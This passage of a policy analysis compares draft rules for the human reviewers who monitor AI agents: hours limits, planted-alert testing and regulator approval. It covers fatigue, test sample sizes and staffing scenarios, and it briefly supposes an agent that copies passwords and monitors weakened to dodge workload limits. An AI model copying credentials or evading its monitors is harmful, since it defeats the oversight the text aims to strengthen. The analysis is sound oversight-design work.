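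Google's *On-Call*, a later chapter, sets a bare minimum of eight people at one site, or five at each of several sites, and adds one spare person per site to allow for absences. Others have questioned these figures. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, reports that a team large enough for the roster often had to cover several services to justify its size, so each engineer had more systems to understand.

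Splitting the monitoring desk between two sites wouldn't reduce its total headcount. Each site would cover 84 hours a week, which takes 2.6 people on 40-hour weeks, so the company would need three at each. The split would remove the night shifts, but if two of the three people at a site were away, the third would have to work all 84 hours.

Google also limits workload, to two incidents per 12-hour shift. An incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing a report, so two fill the shift. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson calls this cap "a fatigue limit". The same method applies to the desk's 15-minute alerts. A reviewer could handle at most 48 in 12 hours without a break. The unofficial template sets the cap at 25, which would leave nearly half the shift for breaks and difficult cases.

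The engineers get time off or extra pay for work outside normal hours, but Google caps the pay at a proportion of salary. The cap discourages people from volunteering for too many shifts. Some nuclear workers had the opposite incentive, which led them to oppose hour limits.

Neither chapter sets a minimum rest period after a night of pages. Google expects most shifts to have no incidents, but an engineer woken by one at 3 a.m. every night for a week would still be within the maximum of two per shift, so a workload limit also needs a rest rule.

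### How long it takes to test the desk

Suppose reviewers detect 95 per cent of planted alerts by day and 90 per cent by night. The number of planted alerts needed in each condition to detect that difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10] / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 431.

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 434 alerts each for day and night, or 868 in total. With that many, the company would detect the difference four times out of five. If there were no difference, it would wrongly report one about once in 20 tests. The test needs this many alerts because it relies on misses, and 434 alerts produce only about 22 misses by day and 43 by night.

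A smaller test can still set an upper limit on the miss rate. A reviewer who misses 5 per cent of planted alerts has just under a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row, so a perfect score on 60 makes a miss rate much above 5 per cent unlikely, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero. Requiring a perfect score would also be harsh, because a reviewer who detects 98 per cent of planted alerts would fail 70 per cent of the time.

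The time needed depends on how many alerts the tester plants. One per shift is 14 a week, or about 4 per cent of the queue, which is around the top of the usual range for fake threats in airport X-rays.

| Question | Planted alerts | Time at one per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Does the desk detect less at night than by day? | 868 | 62 weeks |
| Does one particular reviewer detect less at night? | 868 | 6 years |
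| Is one reviewer's miss rate below about 5 per cent? | 60, with no misses | 21 weeks |

The second test would take longer than most reviewers stay in the job. Crowley found that people most commonly stay in a security operations centre for three to five years. Results from the same reviewer tend to be alike, so we would probably need more than 868 alerts in the first test to learn much about reviewers in general.

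Finishing the day-and-night comparison in 13 weeks would require raising the number of planted alerts to almost five per shift. They would make up a sixth of the queue and take more than an hour of each shift, and reviewers would soon expect them. It would be better for several companies to use the same test. Ten similar desks could together collect 868 results in just over six weeks, provided the planted alerts were equally difficult at every desk.

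The test draft requires something easier to measure, whether detection is above 90 per cent. The tester would plant 182 alerts on night shifts over 26 weeks. A desk with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would almost always pass, one at 85 per cent would fail about 97 times in 100, and one at exactly 90 per cent would have about an even chance of passing. The standard can therefore catch a large and lasting decline, but only after several months.

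### A quiet night

Between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. the monitor raises four alerts, all harmless, and the reviewer dismisses them. Under the hours draft, an auditor can confirm from the login records that she worked 12 hours after a proper break, but not whether she slept during the break or was alert at 4 a.m.

The usual statistics wouldn't show whether the reviewer was awake. According to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the number of incidents handled has been security centres' most reported measure for ten years in a row, cited by 70 per cent of respondents. On this night, that number would be zero in either case.

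The test draft adds one planted alert. Catching it is weak evidence that a reviewer is paying attention, since someone who noticed only half of such alerts would catch it half the time. The time she takes to open it is more informative. A reviewer who leaves an alert unopened for two hours on a quiet night has probably fallen asleep or left the desk. The company can measure this time for real alerts too, so every draft should require it to record when a reviewer opens each one. A reviewer could still sleep and set the computer to wake her when an alert arrives, but then she would at least see it.

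After months of such nights, the company might use the approval draft to ask for an on-call roster. The reviewer would sleep at home, and severe alerts would page her. If pages were rare, she would probably be less tired than on a regular night shift. Under Google's 25 per cent rule, four people could share the roster, with one on call at a time.

The change would also halve the desk hours, cutting the staff needed from 5.25 to 2.6. With that much to gain, the company might present its quietest months as typical. The regulator should ask for at least a year of alert times, results from unannounced practice pages, and a right for staff to start late after being paged at night. It should also require the company to return to a staffed desk if pages exceed an agreed number.

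Some companies would hire an outside firm to cover the night instead, as security centres often do. The hours draft would then need to count the contractor's shifts for other clients, and an auditor would need the firm's records. Otherwise one tired person could watch agents for five companies while staying within each client's limits.

### A three-day incident

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a reviewer escalates an alert about an agent that has copied passwords. An engineer stops the agent, but it takes the company three days to find out what else its agents did. The company wants two reviewers on duty throughout those three days, which requires twelve 12-hour shifts.

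Four people can fill those shifts under the hours draft, two on days and two on nights. Each works three shifts with 12 hours off in between. But if one of them had already worked two shifts before the incident, that person would reach the limit of four in a row and miss the last shift. The company would then have to call in the fifth reviewer or have one person work that shift alone.

The limits also force handovers, and the hospital trials suggest that handovers can lose information. At Google, engineers write a handover note at the end of a shift and read the previous one at the start of the next. These notes work for a list of open problems, but less well for a suspicion that the reviewer can't yet explain.

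The approval draft could provide for this in advance. The regulator might allow 14-hour shifts for up to three days, so that teams overlap for two hours at every handover. The reviewers would still have ten hours off between shifts, though those on nights would have to sleep by day. The company would name someone outside the reviewers' line of management to declare the incident, record the time and report it. If the company declared an incident every other weekend, the regulator would see the pattern and could ask why it hadn't hired more people.

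The test draft gives the least protection here. The company could keep its best reviewer at work for 30 hours without breaking any rule. The tester would probably have to stop planting alerts, because a fake alert could send investigators after an attack that never happened. The desk would then have no measure of performance when fatigue was likely to be worst. Even if the tests continued, one per shift would produce only six results in three days.

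### Two of the five leave

Two reviewers resign in the same month. The remaining three can fill the seat if nobody takes leave or falls ill. Each works two day shifts and two night shifts, then has two days off, for an average of 56 hours a week. With the usual absences, the average would be 70.

Under the hours draft, the 56-hour roster is legal for only two weeks. If the three had been working 42 hours, their six-week averages after two longer weeks would be

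(4 × 42 + 2 × 56) / 6 = 46.7 hours.

A third week would raise them to 49. After that, the company could fill at most 12 of the 14 weekly shifts and would have to pause the agents during the other two.

Two weeks isn't long enough to replace anyone. Google's teams generally expect new hires to take three to nine months to be ready for on-call work. The company could train reserve reviewers from other departments in advance, or run the agents only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. With the shorter hours, the three remaining reviewers would each work about 35 hours a week, even with normal leave, and nobody would work nights. The company would lose half its agents' running time, which is a strong reason to keep its reviewers.

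The test draft lets the company choose the 70-hour weeks. Suppose they reduce detection on night shifts from 95 per cent to 85 per cent for eight weeks. Over 26 weeks, the average would be

(18 × 95 + 8 × 85) / 26 = 91.9 per cent,

and the desk would probably pass. A shorter test period would react sooner but would have fewer results, so more good desks would fail by bad luck.

Under the approval draft, the company could ask to keep the 56-hour roster, which is just within the outer limit of 60 hours in any seven days. It couldn't use planted alerts to show that the roster was as safe, because collecting that evidence would take longer than the shortage should last. A regulator could reasonably approve four more weeks if the company reduced the number of agents, cancelled the reviewers' other duties and had already made offers for the vacant jobs. This approval would resemble a waiver at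 a nuclear plant, except that the company can't grant it to itself. A regulator that kept renewing it would repeat the mistake of the 1982 guidelines.

An auditor should also ask the reviewers, not just their managers, whether the desk has enough people. In the 2026 security survey, 59 per cent of senior leaders said management paid close attention to hiring and retention, but only 32 per cent of practitioners agreed.

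### A day when alerts triple

After a software update, the monitor raises 72 alerts in a shift instead of 24. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 18 hours. The reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and skip her breaks, or keep to 15 minutes and leave at least 24 alerts for the next person, whose own queue may be just as long.

Real security teams often leave alerts unread. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and had seven staff, who investigated 37 per cent of them. That is about 229 alerts per person, or about two minutes for each if all seven worked an eight-hour day and did nothing else. The survey's sponsor sells AI tools for handling alerts, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem, and "investigated" may include cases that software closed.

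The hours draft permits this shift because the reviewer still goes home after 12 hours. It should also limit workload. A cap of 25 alerts per reviewer, as in the template, would require three people that day. A limit on waiting time is probably better, because some alerts take two minutes and others take two hours. The rule could require the company to call in a second reviewer when the oldest alert has waited two hours, and to pause the agents when it has waited four. The times would depend on how much harm an agent could do before someone looked.

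A company could avoid the limit by making the monitor less sensitive, so it should log every change to the monitor's settings, and an auditor should check whether the changes came just after busy days. Some changes would be legitimate, such as grouping duplicate alerts. Google aims for about one alert per incident, so that engineers can work on the problem without repeated pages. If the update caused 48 copies of one false alarm, grouping them would help the reviewer more than an extra colleague would.

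She still has to check that they are copies. Google warns that when the same alert arrives for the fourth time in a week, an engineer is tempted to assume it has the same cause as the first three. If an agent misbehaved during a flood of false alarms, she might dismiss the real alert for the same reason.

The test draft would add one or perhaps two planted alerts to the 72. If one shift in 20 were this busy, collecting just 60 results from busy shifts would take more than a year and a half. The approval draft has the same gap as the hours draft unless the regulator makes a waiting-time limit a condition of approval.

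Repeated overload can also lead to resignations. In a hypothetical example from Google, a team with a limit of two incidents per shift regularly gets five, and some of its engineers leave for quieter teams. At six hours each, five incidents in a 12-hour shift would create 30 hours of work. The desk would notice this overload sooner by tracking waiting times than by tracking hours or resignations, because a growing queue is visible within a day.

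For a single desk, the hours draft with a waiting-time limit is the best starting point. An auditor can check hours and waiting times from records the company already has, but under the test draft would need months of results to detect even a large problem. Planted alerts would still be useful for training and for finding types of harmful behaviour that reviewers often miss. The approval draft would be better for a company with an unusual roster, if the regulator had the expertise to judge the evidence and enough independence to refuse it.

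### Evaluators need a different rule

Expert evaluators, who advise on whether to release a model, don't cover round-the-clock shifts. One may spend three weeks on a single set of tests, and another expert can't simply take over at 7 p.m. A 12-hour daily limit would prevent the longest days but do little about a month of 11-hour days before a launch. A limit on average weekly hours and a regular day off would address that better.

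Salaried experts often don't log their hours, and they can think about a problem or read a paper at home without leaving a record. A company could therefore appear to meet an hours limit while its evaluators worked every weekend. An auditor could more easily verify how much time the company gave them. A rule could require ten working days, for instance, between delivery of the final version of a model and the evaluators' recommendation. If the developers changed the model substantially, the ten days would start again. The auditor could check the dates in the company's records of model versions and messages.

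The developers could call a large change minor to avoid restarting the clock, so the evaluators should decide which changes restart it. The evaluators would also need the right to ask for more time, and the company would have to record each request and its response. If evaluators asked for more time before every launch and never got it, ten days would be too short or the team too small.

Planted flaws could test evaluators too. A colleague might hide a known dangerous ability in a test model and see whether the evaluators find it. But a team that did ten evaluations a year, with one planted flaw in each, would need six years to collect 60 results. These exercises could expose a weak method, but they couldn't show whether tiredness had affected a particular recommendation. A second evaluator who hadn't worked on the tests could review the recommendation before it went to the company's leaders,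 and no one should have to sign it at the end of an all-night session.
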